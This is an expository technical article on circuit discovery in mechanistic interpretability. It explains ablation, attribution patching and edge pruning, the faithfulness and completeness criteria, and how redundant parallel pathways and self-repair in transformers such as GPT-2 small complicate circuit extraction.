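# Redundant Parallel Mechanisms in Neural Network Circuit Discovery

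## How circuits are extracted from a neural network

Circuit discovery is part of mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies which computations inside a trained neural network produce its outputs. A researcher picks one narrow behaviour of a model, such as completing a sentence with the right name, and searches for a circuit, a small set of the model's components and connections that accounts for the behaviour. Researchers found the first circuits through slow manual experiments. Since 2023, algorithms have done much of the search, typically by testing the effect of removing individual connections and keeping those that matter to the behaviour.

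Such a search can discard working parts of a mechanism when a network does the same job in more than one place. If either of two pathways can produce the right answer, deleting one changes little, so the algorithm treats it as dispensable. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) encountered this problem in *Interpretability in the Wild*, which was, to their knowledge, the largest attempt until then to reverse-engineer a natural behaviour of a language model from end to end. Their example, a sentence with two names, is still the standard test case.

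### The model as a graph

Nearly all of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer turns each token of the prompt (a word or a piece of one) into a vector and passes the vectors through layers of attention heads, which move information from one token position to another, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each position separately. Heads and MLPs pass information to each other through the residual stream, a running sum of vectors at each position. Each component reads the current sum and adds its output to it. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into logits, one raw score for every token that could come next.

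Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, write the output of component $i$ as

$$y_i = f_i\Big(y_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{i-1} y_j\Big),$$

where $y_0$ is the embedded prompt and the other terms are the outputs of earlier components. Because the input is a plain sum, it splits into one term for each earlier component, and a researcher can treat each term as a separate connection. The result is the computational graph. Its nodes are the components, and an edge $j \to i$ means that component $i$ reads what component $j$ wrote. Edges can span many layers, since an early output stays in the sum until the end.

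Researchers choose how finely to divide the model into nodes. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) splits each attention head into separate nodes for its query and key (which determine the positions the head attends to), its value (the information it takes from those positions) and its output. At that level, GPT-2 small, a model of 117 million parameters with 12 layers of 12 heads, has about 32,000 edges, and CodeLlama-13B has 3.88 million. A circuit is a subgraph of this graph, proposed as the explanation of one behaviour.

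### Ablation

Researchers test whether a component or an edge matters by ablating it, which means replacing its activation with something uninformative and observing how the output changes. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero, which is simple but arbitrary, because later components may rely on its usual average as a constant offset. Wang and colleagues got noisy results with zero ablation, so they switched to mean ablation, which substitutes the average activation over a reference set of sentences. Their reference sentences had the same grammar as the test sentences but three unrelated names, so the average preserved the grammatical information and erased the information about which name occurs twice.

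Interchange ablation replaces a component's value with the value that component took on one other input. Conmy and colleagues credit Chan and colleagues (2022) with the argument that zeros and averages push the network too far from states that real inputs could produce. Conmy and colleagues chose interchange ablation because more interpretability projects had used it, and it is also the default in most later work. When the target is an edge $j \to i$ rather than a whole component, only component $i$ receives the substitute, and every other component that takes input from $j$ still receives the original value.

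### Noising and denoising on one prompt

In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, a model completes a prompt such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct continuation is "Mary", the name that is not the subject of the second clause. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" gives a corrupted prompt whose correct answer is "John". A convenient measure is the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", which is positive on the original prompt and should be negative on the corrupted one. Wang and colleagues measured a mean logit difference of 3.56 in GPT-2 small over 100,000 uncorrupted sentences, and the correct name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

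Noising tests whether a component is necessary for the model's behaviour. The researcher runs the corrupted prompt and stores its activations, then runs the original prompt (the clean run) while overwriting one component's activation with its stored corrupted value. If the logit difference drops, the model needed that component's clean value to give its answer. Denoising tests for sufficiency by inserting one clean activation into the corrupted run. If the preference for "Mary" comes back, that activation was enough to restore the behaviour.

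In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress that noising and denoising are not symmetric. They describe a hypothetical model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using one attention head, which copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and one later neuron, which responds to the combination. Noising the head, the neuron or the embeddings of the two words breaks the completion. Denoising one component at a time restores the completion only at the neuron. Denoising the head alone fails because "Peace" is still corrupted, whereas denoising the neuron works because its clean activation already contains the result of everything upstream of it. A successful denoising patch late in the network is therefore weak evidence about which earlier components the behaviour requires.

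Patching can find only components that respond to the difference between the two prompts, so the choice of corrupted prompt matters as much as the direction of patching. In the example above, the corruption changes both the correct name and its position in the sentence, from first to second. The alternative "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" changes the correct name but leaves the answer in first position, so patching a component that tracks only position would have no effect.

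### The IOI circuit of GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits, looking first for attention heads that affect the output directly, then for heads that affect those heads, and so on. They used a form of interchange ablation restricted to chosen paths. They found 26 heads in seven classes, which together find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other.

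At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and record that the name has occurred before, and where. Induction heads at the same position produce much the same signal by attending to the token just after the first "John", where previous-token heads have recorded what came before it. At the end of the prompt, S-inhibition heads (S for subject) pick up this signal and steer the name mover heads away from both occurrences of "John". The name mover heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. To check the copying, the researchers computed what each name mover head would write if it attended perfectly to a given name. That name was among the top five candidates more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

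The other two classes are negative and backup name movers. The two negative heads push against the correct answer, perhaps as a hedge against confident mistakes. The backup heads take over the copying only when the ordinary name movers are removed. The researchers left MLPs intact throughout and did not explain their role, which limits how far the circuit can be relied on as a reference answer.

### Faithfulness and sparsity

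To run a circuit by itself, one ablates everything outside it. Faithfulness is how closely the output then matches that of the full model. In the IOI case the circuit's mean logit difference fell short of the model's by 0.46, or 13% of 3.56, which is the source of the often-repeated figure of 87%. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, use a normalised version:

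$$f(\mathcal{C}) = \frac{m(\mathcal{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\mathcal{N}) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

Here $m$ is the logit difference, $\mathcal{N}$ the full model, $\mathcal{C}$ the circuit and $\varnothing$ the model with every component ablated. A value of 0 means the circuit recovers nothing, and a value of 1 means it matches the model. Values can exceed 1 because a circuit that leaves out components such as the negative name movers can favour the right answer more strongly than the model does. Whether that counts as a success depends on the purpose, so the benchmark gives each method two scores across a range of circuit sizes, one for how well its circuits perform and one for how close their values are to 1.

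Many papers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence instead, which compares the full probability distributions over the next token and is zero when they are identical. It also measures changes unrelated to the two names, which can be an advantage or a drawback.

Evaluations also differ in which edges they count as outside the circuit. Some keep every outgoing edge of any node that supplies an edge to the circuit, while others keep only the selected edges. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found that keeping the extra edges raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. A faithfulness score therefore means little unless readers know which method produced it.

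The full model is perfectly faithful to itself, so faithfulness is only informative alongside circuit size. The usual measure of size is sparsity, $1 - |\mathcal{C}|/|\mathcal{G}|$, where $|\mathcal{C}|$ and $|\mathcal{G}|$ are the numbers of edges in the circuit and in the whole graph. Increasing sparsity tends to reduce faithfulness, so each discovery method in effect trades one for the other.

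### Greedy search, gradient estimates and learned masks

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, sort the methods into three families and note that most published work relies on noising. The oldest of the standard algorithms is ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), which Conmy and colleagues introduced as a mechanical version of what researchers had been doing by hand. It is a greedy search:

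1. Start with the subgraph $H$ equal to the full graph $G$, and choose a threshold $\tau$.
2. Go through the nodes from the output back towards the input. At each node, take its incoming edges one at a time.
3. Remove the edge provisionally, by giving it its corrupted activation, and call the result $H_{\text{new}}$.
4. If $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,H_{\text{new}}) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,H) < \tau$, make the removal permanent. Otherwise put the edge back.

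The edges that remain at the end form the circuit, and a higher $\tau$ gives a smaller one. On a task where GPT-2 small must complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of the 32,000 edges, and earlier manual work had already found all 68. The test in step 4 compares the new subgraph with the current one, so whether an edge is kept depends on which edges ACDC has already removed. This is one reason results vary between runs. The procedure also takes a lot of compute, since every edge needs its own forward passes.

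Gradient estimation avoids that cost. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, approximate the effect of corrupting an edge with the first-order term of a Taylor series. If the edge carries activation $e_{\text{clean}}$ in the clean run and $e_{\text{corr}}$ in the corrupted run, and $L$ is the metric, then

$$L(x_{\text{clean}} \mid \mathrm{do}(E = e_{\text{corr}})) \approx L(x_{\text{clean}}) + (e_{\text{corr}} - e_{\text{clean}})^{\top} \frac{\partial L}{\partial e_{\text{clean}}}.$$

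The left side is the metric after an actual intervention on edge $E$. The second term on the right is the edge's attribution score, which is the change in activation the intervention would cause multiplied by the metric's sensitivity to small changes in that activation. Two forward passes and one backward pass yield the scores of all edges at once. Edge attribution patching (EAP) averages the scores over many prompt pairs, ranks the edges by absolute value and keeps the top $k$. KL divergence from the full model does not work as the metric here because it is at its minimum when nothing has changed, so its gradient there is zero and every edge would score zero.

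EAP's scores only roughly approximate the measured effects. On a small model that completes Python documentation, Syed and colleagues compared the two and found an $R^2$ of only 0.27, with the scores about twice as large as the effects overall. Yet EAP recovered the hand-found circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks, so ranking edges evidently works despite considerable error in the individual scores. The hand-found circuits are also imperfect, as both papers acknowledge, which limits what the comparison can establish. A later variant, EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), reduces the error by averaging the gradient at several points between the corrupted and the clean input instead of using the gradient at only one end.

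Both approaches treat edges singly. The third family optimises over all of them together. In Edge Pruning, Bhaskar and colleagues freeze the model's weights and attach to each edge a trainable number $z_{ji}$ between 0 and 1, which blends the clean activation $y_j$ with the corrupted one $\tilde{y}_j$. Component $i$ then receives

$$\sum_{j<i} \big( z_{ji}\, y_j + (1 - z_{ji})\, \tilde{y}_j \big).$$

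A mask value of 1 keeps the edge and 0 replaces it. Gradient descent adjusts the masks to solve

$$\arg\min_{\mathcal{C}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,\tilde{x})}\big[ D\big(p_{\mathcal{G}}(y \mid x) \,\|\, p_{\mathcal{C}}(y \mid x, \tilde{x})\big) \big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad 1 - |\mathcal{C}|/|\mathcal{G}| \ge c,$$

that is, to keep the circuit's predictions close to the model's while at least a share $c$ of the edges is gone. In practice a penalty term enforces the constraint, with a target that rises during training so that edges disappear gradually. At the end the method rounds each mask to 0 or 1 at a threshold such as 0.5. On an IOI dataset with many sentence templates, Edge Pruning needed 2.65 times fewer edges than the next-best method for the same faithfulness. It also scaled to CodeLlama-13B, where circuits with about 0.04% of the edges matched the full model on a logic task.

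### What researchers use now

The three original algorithms are still used, though EAP-IG has largely replaced plain EAP. When Mueller and colleagues compared methods on models up to Llama-3.1 8B, the EAP-IG variant that interpolates between input embeddings had the best average performance. Measuring each edge's effect exactly was too slow for the larger models and not reliably better where it was feasible. On the IOI task in Qwen-2.5 0.5B, the faithfulness of circuits found by exact patching differed from 1 by an average of 0.49 across circuit sizes, compared with 0.02 for EAP-IG. The exact method ran on fewer examples, which may explain part of the gap. But the researchers also note that the effect of removing one edge, however accurately measured, may be a poor predictor of the effect of removing several.

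The entries to a 2025 competition built on the benchmark mostly refined existing scores. One successful team averaged several attribution methods with a version of Edge Pruning that started from EAP-IG scores, and another discarded edges whose scores changed sign between samples of the data (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*).

The same methods recur in papers from 2026. EAP-IG is the recommended default in *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to Gemma 3 4B, Qwen 3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B and accepts the smallest circuit that reaches 85% faithfulness. ACDC remains practical for smaller models, and Bayat Makou and colleagues used it to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) uses ACDC, EAP-IG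 and Edge Pruning side by side, and *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares ACDC, both attribution methods and a learned mask at matched circuit sizes.

When the true circuit is known, search methods now identify its edges only slightly better than estimation methods do. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) reports mean scores of 0.956 for ACDC, a search method, and 0.949 and 0.896 for the estimation methods EAP-IG and EAP. The score is the probability that a method ranks a true circuit edge above one outside the circuit, so random ranking would score 0.5.

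### Two definitions of completeness

ACDC's threshold, EAP's ranking and Edge Pruning's objective do not reward a circuit for including every pathway that matters. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model with two identical, separate pathways, $C_1$ and $C_2$, either of which is enough to produce the answer. A circuit with only $C_1$ is perfectly faithful and sparser than one with both, but it is an incomplete account of the model because it omits $C_2$.

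Their remedy was a criterion they called completeness. Let $F$ be the mean logit difference, $M$ the model and $C$ the circuit. For every subset $K$ of the circuit, the incompleteness score

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small. In words, circuit and model should respond alike to every knockout of circuit parts. The one-pathway circuit fails when $K$ is all of $C_1$: the circuit is then empty, while the model carries on with $C_2$.

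Testing every subset is impractical. A circuit of 26 heads has $2^{26}$ subsets, about 67 million, and each requires averaging over the dataset for both the circuit and the model. The version of the IOI circuit that Conmy and colleagues used as a reference has 1,041 edges, so its number of subsets has more than 300 digits. Wang and colleagues therefore tested only a sample of subsets. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small scores, which suggested that their circuit was complete, but a greedy search for damaging subsets then found scores as high as 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. The best-studied circuit in the field therefore fails the test that Wang and colleagues set for it, which the two easier sampling methods had not revealed.

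Later work often replaces this criterion with a removal test, which takes the whole circuit out of the model and checks whether the model fails at the task. Chen and colleagues use this test because, they argue, sampling too few subsets makes the older score unreliable. Their score, $D(\mathcal{G} \setminus \mathcal{C} \,\|\, \mathcal{G})$, requires a single comparison, and a larger value is better. The one-pathway circuit fails this test too, since the model still has $C_2$.

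The removal test is essentially one case of the older criterion, where $K$ is the entire circuit, so it is easier to pass. (With $K$ empty, the older criterion reduces to faithfulness.) If a behaviour needs two components jointly, a circuit that contains only one of them passes, because removing either one makes the model fail. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues found that the first MLP was the only one whose individual removal seriously harmed performance on the IOI task. A circuit consisting of that MLP alone would do well on the removal test but explain almost nothing about how the model picks a name.

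## Parallel pathways that each do part of the work

Networks also have parallel pathways that are not interchangeable, unlike the identical pair in Wang and colleagues' example. Each pathway may compute a different part of the answer or contribute some of the evidence for it, and in both cases removing one makes the network perform worse. Researchers have described both kinds, but they have seldom removed the pathways one at a time, and the two kinds are hard to tell apart without doing so.

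### Copies that cover each other's errors

Modular addition is addition that wraps around, as on a clock face, where 10 + 3 gives 1. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers to do this with 59 numbers instead of 12. In the networks they examined most closely, the embedding places the numbers on several circles. On each circle, the number $a$ sits at $(\cos w_k a, \sin w_k a)$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/59$ and each circle has its own whole number $k$, so neighbours on one circle can be far apart on another.

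The networks read an answer off a circle in one of two ways. The clock algorithm, which earlier researchers had already found, adds the angles of the two inputs. This requires multiplying coordinates, which attention makes possible. The pizza algorithm averages the two points and works out which slice of the disc the midpoint falls in, which requires only absolute values. For inputs $a$ and $b$, one circle gives a candidate answer $c$ the logit

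$$Q_{\text{clock}} = \cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big) \quad\text{or}\quad Q_{\text{pizza}} = \big|\cos\big(w_k(a-b)/2\big)\big|\,\cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big).$$

The extra factor is the weakness of the pizza algorithm. When $a$ and $b$ lie almost opposite each other on the circle, their midpoint is close to the centre, so the factor is close to zero and the circle barely distinguishes one answer from another. A circle with a different $k$ puts the same two numbers in different places, so it can distinguish the answers in some cases where the first circle cannot.

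Zhong and colleagues isolated each circle by keeping only two dimensions of the embedding at a time. A pizza network reached 32.8% accuracy with one circle, failing at particular values of $a-b$, and 91.4% with the first three. In a related network without attention, they found from the weights that most hidden units handled only one circle, so the parallel computations interfered little with each other.

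The pizza network also had three companion circles, arranged so that pairs nearly opposite on a main circle were close together on its companion. This arrangement seems well suited to correcting the pizza's weakness, but removing all three companions only lowered accuracy to 99.7%. Early in the training of such a network, removing one companion circle lowered accuracy more, from 99.7% to 97.9%. The researchers conjecture that training builds the companions as a correction and later reduces their influence. A pathway can evidently remain visible in the weights after the network has mostly stopped using it.

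It is less clear whether a single network runs the clock and pizza algorithms together. Zhong and colleagues demonstrated several instances of the pizza algorithm running in parallel. Their networks also shifted gradually from one algorithm to the other as they varied the strength of attention. This suggested that some networks were hybrids, with some circles of each type, but they did not analyze the parts of such a hybrid.

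Two papers from 2025 argue that pizza and clock networks use the same algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) groups neurons by frequency and finds the same pattern in a network of each type. In the pizza network's frequency-15 group, a neuron that responds strongly to a number also responds strongly to the numbers 4 above and 4 below it, since 59/15 is about 3.93. Such a group can narrow the answer to a set of evenly spaced candidates, and groups with other spacings together identify which one is correct. The paper compares this to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders under several divisors. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of trained circuits and also concluded that both architectures implement one algorithm,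 through geometrically equivalent representations. Even with a single algorithm, the network still has parallel groups, and on the remainder account it needs several of them to identify an answer.

### Contributions to one total

Factual recall is the clearest example in language models of pathways whose contributions add up. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) studied how Pythia-2.8b completes prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". They used 106 prompts covering ten relations, such as the country a landmark is in or the sport a person plays.

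They used direct logit attribution, which relies on the residual stream being a sum. The step from the stream to the logits is close to linear, so one can convert each component's output into its own contribution to every logit. An attention head's output is itself a weighted sum over the tokens it attends to. Chughtai and colleagues used this to split each head's contribution between the subject ("The Colosseum") and the relation ("is in the country of"). They found four mechanisms:

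- Subject heads draw at least ten times as much of their support for the right answer from the subject as from the relation. They promote facts about the Colosseum, such as Italy and Rome, more or less regardless of the question. On "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a subject head still promotes "basketball".
- Relation heads have the opposite ratio. They promote many countries, with no preference for the correct one.
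- Mixed heads do both, reading from the two parts of the prompt.
- MLPs at the last token promote a broad range of answers of the right type, much as relation heads do.

"Italy" ranks highest because it is the answer that both the subject and the relation support. The next two of the candidates the researchers checked fit this account. "Albania" is a country with no connection to the Colosseum, and "Rome" is connected to it but is not a country.

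Chughtai and colleagues call a mechanism additive if several components each raise the correct logit, the components favour different sets of answers, and their sum favours the correct answer even where a single component would not. The second condition rules out identical copies. Their example is a classifier for divisibility by 6. One circuit adds 1 to the "true" logit for numbers divisible by 2, another adds 1 for numbers divisible by 3, and a constant bias of 1.5 counts against "true". A multiple of 6 therefore scores +0.5, and a number that passes only one test scores −0.5.

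Attribution measures a head's direct contribution to the logit, which can differ from how much the logit would change if the head were removed. Later components can compensate for the removal, and normalisation rescales what remains. To test whether the strongest relation heads depend on the subject, Chughtai and colleagues patched in activations from a different subject and found no average drop in performance. The patched heads still promote countries, so this result does not show that the model can do without them. The researchers did not try to quantify how much each mechanism matters.

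Their account also shows that the IOI circuit is incomplete. A model that completes the sentence with "Mary" has to determine both that a name should come next and which name. Any component that raises the logits of "Mary" and "John" equally leaves the logit difference unchanged, so a search based on that metric cannot find the pathway that makes a name likely.

### Several sources for the same answer

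When a language model writes out its reasoning before it answers (chain-of-thought), the same token may be available in more than one place. Dutta, Singh and colleagues (2024) examined this in Llama-2 7B in *How to think step-by-step*, using puzzles about invented creatures so that the model could not rely on memorised facts. In a typical puzzle, the model is told that tumpuses are bright, lempuses are tumpuses and Max is a lempus, and is then asked whether Max is bright. The researchers divided the written solution into ten steps. In some the model chooses the next statement, in some it copies one and in others it draws a conclusion.

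For each step, the researchers ablated between 475 and 663 of the model's 1,024 attention heads, keeping enough to preserve 88% to 100% of the accuracy. Among the remaining heads, they found several at every step that write the answer token directly, all in the second half of the network. They then worked backwards through the heads that feed into these heads to trace the token's source. Some pathways carried it from the question and some from the reasoning the model had already written. Others took it from the worked examples at the start of the prompt, where the same invented word played a different role, so these pathways produced the right token from the wrong source. Steps that draw a conclusion relied more on the model's earlier text, whereas copying steps took their answers from the question.

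This is good evidence that one token can have several sources, but it doesn't show how much each source contributes. Dutta and colleagues avoided switching off single pathways because other components tend to compensate. They also traced the pathways after removing about half the heads, so the intact model may weight those pathways differently or use others as well.

Later papers have described the finding in stronger terms than the tracing supports. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) credits Dutta and colleagues with showing that models solve a problem by shortcut while also following the written steps, and that the two pathways converge in later layers. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of multi-step reasoning, gives a similar account. But a head that copies a word from the question at one step has not solved the puzzle by itself.

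Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic describe a simpler case of two routes to one answer in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They traced Claude 3.5 Haiku with attribution graphs, which map how interpretable features influence each other and the output on a single prompt. The features come from a substitute model trained to imitate the original's MLPs. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activates features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to lead to "Austin". The graph also contains a direct connection from Dallas to Austin that bypasses Texas. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento", so the two-step route does affect the answer. But the swap also added evidence for Sacramento, so it does not show whether the direct route could have produced "Austin" without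 the Texas features.

### Different parts of one task

The same Anthropic study found that the model splits ordinary addition between two pathways. For 36 + 59, one pathway estimates the sum, while the other works out the last digit from the 6 and the 9. The two are active together and lead to the same output token, but neither could replace the other, because the estimate alone cannot distinguish 95 from 94 and a last digit of 5 is equally consistent with 85.

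Pathways can also divide a task by position in the sequence. Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, trained a 2.42-million-parameter transformer on sequences of five-number vectors. Each sequence follows its own rule $x_{i+1} = Ux_i$, where $U$ is a random rotation or reflection. Every prompt interleaves pieces of several sequences, and a label before each piece identifies its sequence. When a label reappears, the model has to resume that sequence where it left off.

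When the model predicts the first vector after the label, the label is the only clue to which sequence is returning. From the second vector on, the model could also recognise the sequence from the vector it has just seen. When Daniels and colleagues replaced the label with that of a different sequence, the error on the first vector rose sharply, but later predictions barely changed. They then built prompts in which every sequence reached the same vector at the point of return, so that this vector no longer identified the sequence. The first prediction remained accurate, but with two sequences in the prompt, the squared error on the second rose from about 0.01 to nearly 1, even though the label still contained all the information the model needed.

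The separation is incomplete. After enough training, a label that had never appeared in the prompt disturbed the later predictions, so that pathway is somewhat sensitive to labels.

The researchers then ran a modified version of Edge Pruning once for each prediction. It selected 200 of the 32,936 edges for the first vector and 40 for the second, and the two circuits shared no edges. That alone would be weak evidence of separate mechanisms, because Bayat Makou and colleagues found that circuits extracted from rare and common words looked different but worked equally well on each other's inputs. Here, each circuit does poorly on the other's prediction. The first-vector circuit has a squared error of 0.01 on its own prediction and 0.64 on the other, and the second-vector circuit has 0.02 and 0.32. Bayat Makou and colleagues also trained small transformers to copy from the prompt under one cue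 and answer from memory under another. Direct ablation confirmed that the two rules used different components, and circuit discovery then found differences in both structure and function. This kind of comparison can therefore detect separate mechanisms.

The 0% figure still needs some caution because Daniels and colleagues pruned on only one arrangement of five sequences, using a model from an earlier training run. Their method also does not require the selected edges to form an unbroken path from input to output. In addition, the two circuits produce different outputs, so they are not two ways of reaching the same prediction.

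### Telling the relations apart

Two pathways that contribute to the same output can be related in three ways. They can compute different necessary parts, add to one sum, or stand in for each other. Recent papers formalise these relations as AND, ADDER and OR gates. The test that separates them is to remove one pathway, then only the other, then both, and to record the damage each time. Suppose that removing both lowers the logit difference by 3:

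| Relation | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both | Interaction term |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Different necessary parts | 3 | 3 | 3 | −3 |
| Adding to one sum | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Standing in for each other | 0 | 0 | 3 | +3 |

The interaction term is the damage from removing both pathways minus the sum of the damages from removing each one separately. Real pathways often fall between these rows, and the sign of the term then shows which kind of relationship they tend toward. Removing only one pathway is not enough to tell, because if removing A does little damage, A may be a minor contributor or B may be compensating for its loss. Even the full pairwise test can miss redundancy among three pathways, because if any one of them is enough, removing any two does no harm and every pairwise interaction is zero. The three sources of answers in Llama-2 could be related in this way, and only removing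 all three together would reveal it.

The result also depends on the metric. In the divisibility example, a multiple of 6 has a logit of +0.5. Removing either circuit lowers the logit by 1 and removing both lowers it by 2, so the interaction is zero and the circuits add. Measured by accuracy, however, removing either circuit turns a right answer into a wrong one, so the same two circuits look like different necessary parts. If the bias were 0.5 instead of 1.5, the classifier would accept any number divisible by 2 or 3. It would then still accept a multiple of 6 after losing either circuit, but not after losing both, so accuracy would make the circuits look like stand-ins for each other. The accuracy figures for the pizza circles have the same limitation. They show that several circles together do better than one, but not how their logits combine.

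## Backup components and self-repair

The backup name movers in the IOI circuit are the best-documented case of components that stand in for others. Wang and colleagues found them by knocking out the name movers and looking for heads whose direct effect on the answer had changed.

In self-repair, a behaviour partly survives an ablation because later parts of the network change their output. Researchers disagree about whether the network is reacting to the damage, as the term suggests, or continuing to do what it did before.

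### The hand-off in the IOI circuit

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how the work shifts between heads in GPT-2 small. They set the outputs of the three name movers to zero and used direct logit attribution to split the logit difference among the attention heads, before and after:

| Source | Intact model | Name movers removed | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
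| 3 name movers | 2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| 8 backup name movers | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.11 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.16 |
| Whole model | 2.57 | 2.29 | −0.28 |

The name movers' direct contribution is almost as large as the entire logit difference, yet removing them reduces the model's preference for the right name by only about a tenth. The backups triple their contribution, but this accounts for only about half of the recovery. The other half comes from heads outside the documented backup group, including the two negative name movers, which normally reduce that preference. The heads' contributions do not add up to the full logit difference because MLPs and other parts of the model also contribute.

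Removing only the eight backups lowers the logit difference by 0.30, and removing all eleven heads lowers it by 1.30. The interaction term is therefore 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.72, and its positive sign indicates that the two groups compensate for each other. Gong and colleagues describe the joint damage as 1.9 times the sum of the separate effects, but that sum, 0.67, comes from removing the eleven heads one at a time. The joint damage is about 2.2 times the sum of the two group effects. With all eleven heads removed, the model still keeps half of its logit difference and chooses the right name on 71% of prompts, so some redundancy lies outside the documented groups.

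Removing heads one at a time gives a misleading picture of both groups. Removing a single name mover causes an average drop of 0.10, although the average name mover contributes 0.84 directly. Removing a single backup causes a drop of about 0.05. A threshold high enough to exclude minor heads could easily exclude the backups, and might exclude some name movers too.

Gong and colleagues also tested whether the model depends on the backups' change in output. They removed the name movers and held the backups at their outputs from the intact model. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57. This is about half of the growth in the backups' direct contribution, possibly because other heads adjusted in turn.

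### The Hydra effect

Self-repair also occurs in larger models and on other tasks. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family as it completed factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. They removed whole attention layers instead of single heads by replacing each layer's output with its output on another prompt. They repeated this with 15 different prompts because the results varied considerably between prompts.

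"The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations" compares two measures of each layer's importance, its direct contribution to the logit of the model's top answer and the drop in that logit when the layer is ablated. The drop should be at least as large as the direct contribution, since ablation removes the layer's own output and also deprives later layers of information they may need. But the drop was smaller on most prompts and in most layers, and the two measures had little correlation outside the late layers.

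The researchers then recomputed every layer's direct contribution after an ablation to see where the compensation came from. When they ablated attention layer 18 in one example, attention layer 20 contributed substantially more, while the other attention layers barely changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off, though they note that the compensation is partial. Late MLP layers also contributed to the recovery. They had been lowering the top answer's logit, and they lowered it less once the ablated attention layer no longer raised it.

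Self-repair can arise without dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it does not rely too heavily on any one of them. This model developed spare capacity even though its training used neither dropout nor related techniques that skip whole layers at random. Dropout might still strengthen self-repair in models that use it.

Layer 20 may only make up the missing contribution to the answer, or it may also reproduce information that other layers would have taken from layer 18. McGrath and colleagues point out that telling these possibilities apart would require ablating several layers together.

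### Measuring repair on ordinary text

Both studies used narrow sets of prompts. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the effect in ordinary text, ablating individual heads in several families of models. For Pythia-1B they used a million tokens of The Pile, the dataset on which the model had trained. They define the repair of a head as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta DE_{\text{head}},$$

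where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the logit of the correct next token and $\Delta DE_{\text{head}}$ is the change in the head's direct effect on it. Suppose a head contributes 0.5 to the correct logit, and replacing its output with one from unrelated text brings that contribution to about zero. If the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The same calculation for the three IOI name movers, using the logit difference instead of a single logit, gives −0.28 + 2.52 = 2.24, or 89% of what they contributed.

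Most heads matter on only a few tokens, so Rushing and Nanda averaged each head's repair over the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair across models of different sizes and families. The repair was imperfect, and ablating these heads still caused a small but noticeable loss.

Self-repair varied greatly from token to token. Two heads in Pythia-410M were repaired on average, but on individual tokens the compensation ranged from almost nothing to more than the head had originally contributed, in which case ablation improved the prediction. For another head in the same model, Rushing and Nanda found no clear relation between its direct effect on a token and the change in the logit after ablation, even though its direct effects were often large. They concluded that self-repair probably has no single mechanistic explanation.

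### Repair through normalisation

Some of the repair requires no response from any head or neuron. Before a transformer converts the residual stream into logits, a normalisation step (LayerNorm) divides the stream by a factor $S$ that is proportional to its length. An ablation can shorten the stream, and dividing by a smaller number then enlarges everything that is left. If $S'$ is the factor after the ablation and only the final normalisation responds, then

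$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta DE_{\text{head}}.$$

The first term is the boost to the rest of the prediction, and it can be large even when the factor barely changes. If a correct token has a logit of 15, a head contributes 0.5 of it, and ablating the head raises $S/S'$ to 1.02, then the first term adds 0.30 and the second subtracts 0.51. The logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, so more than half of the loss appears to be repaired.

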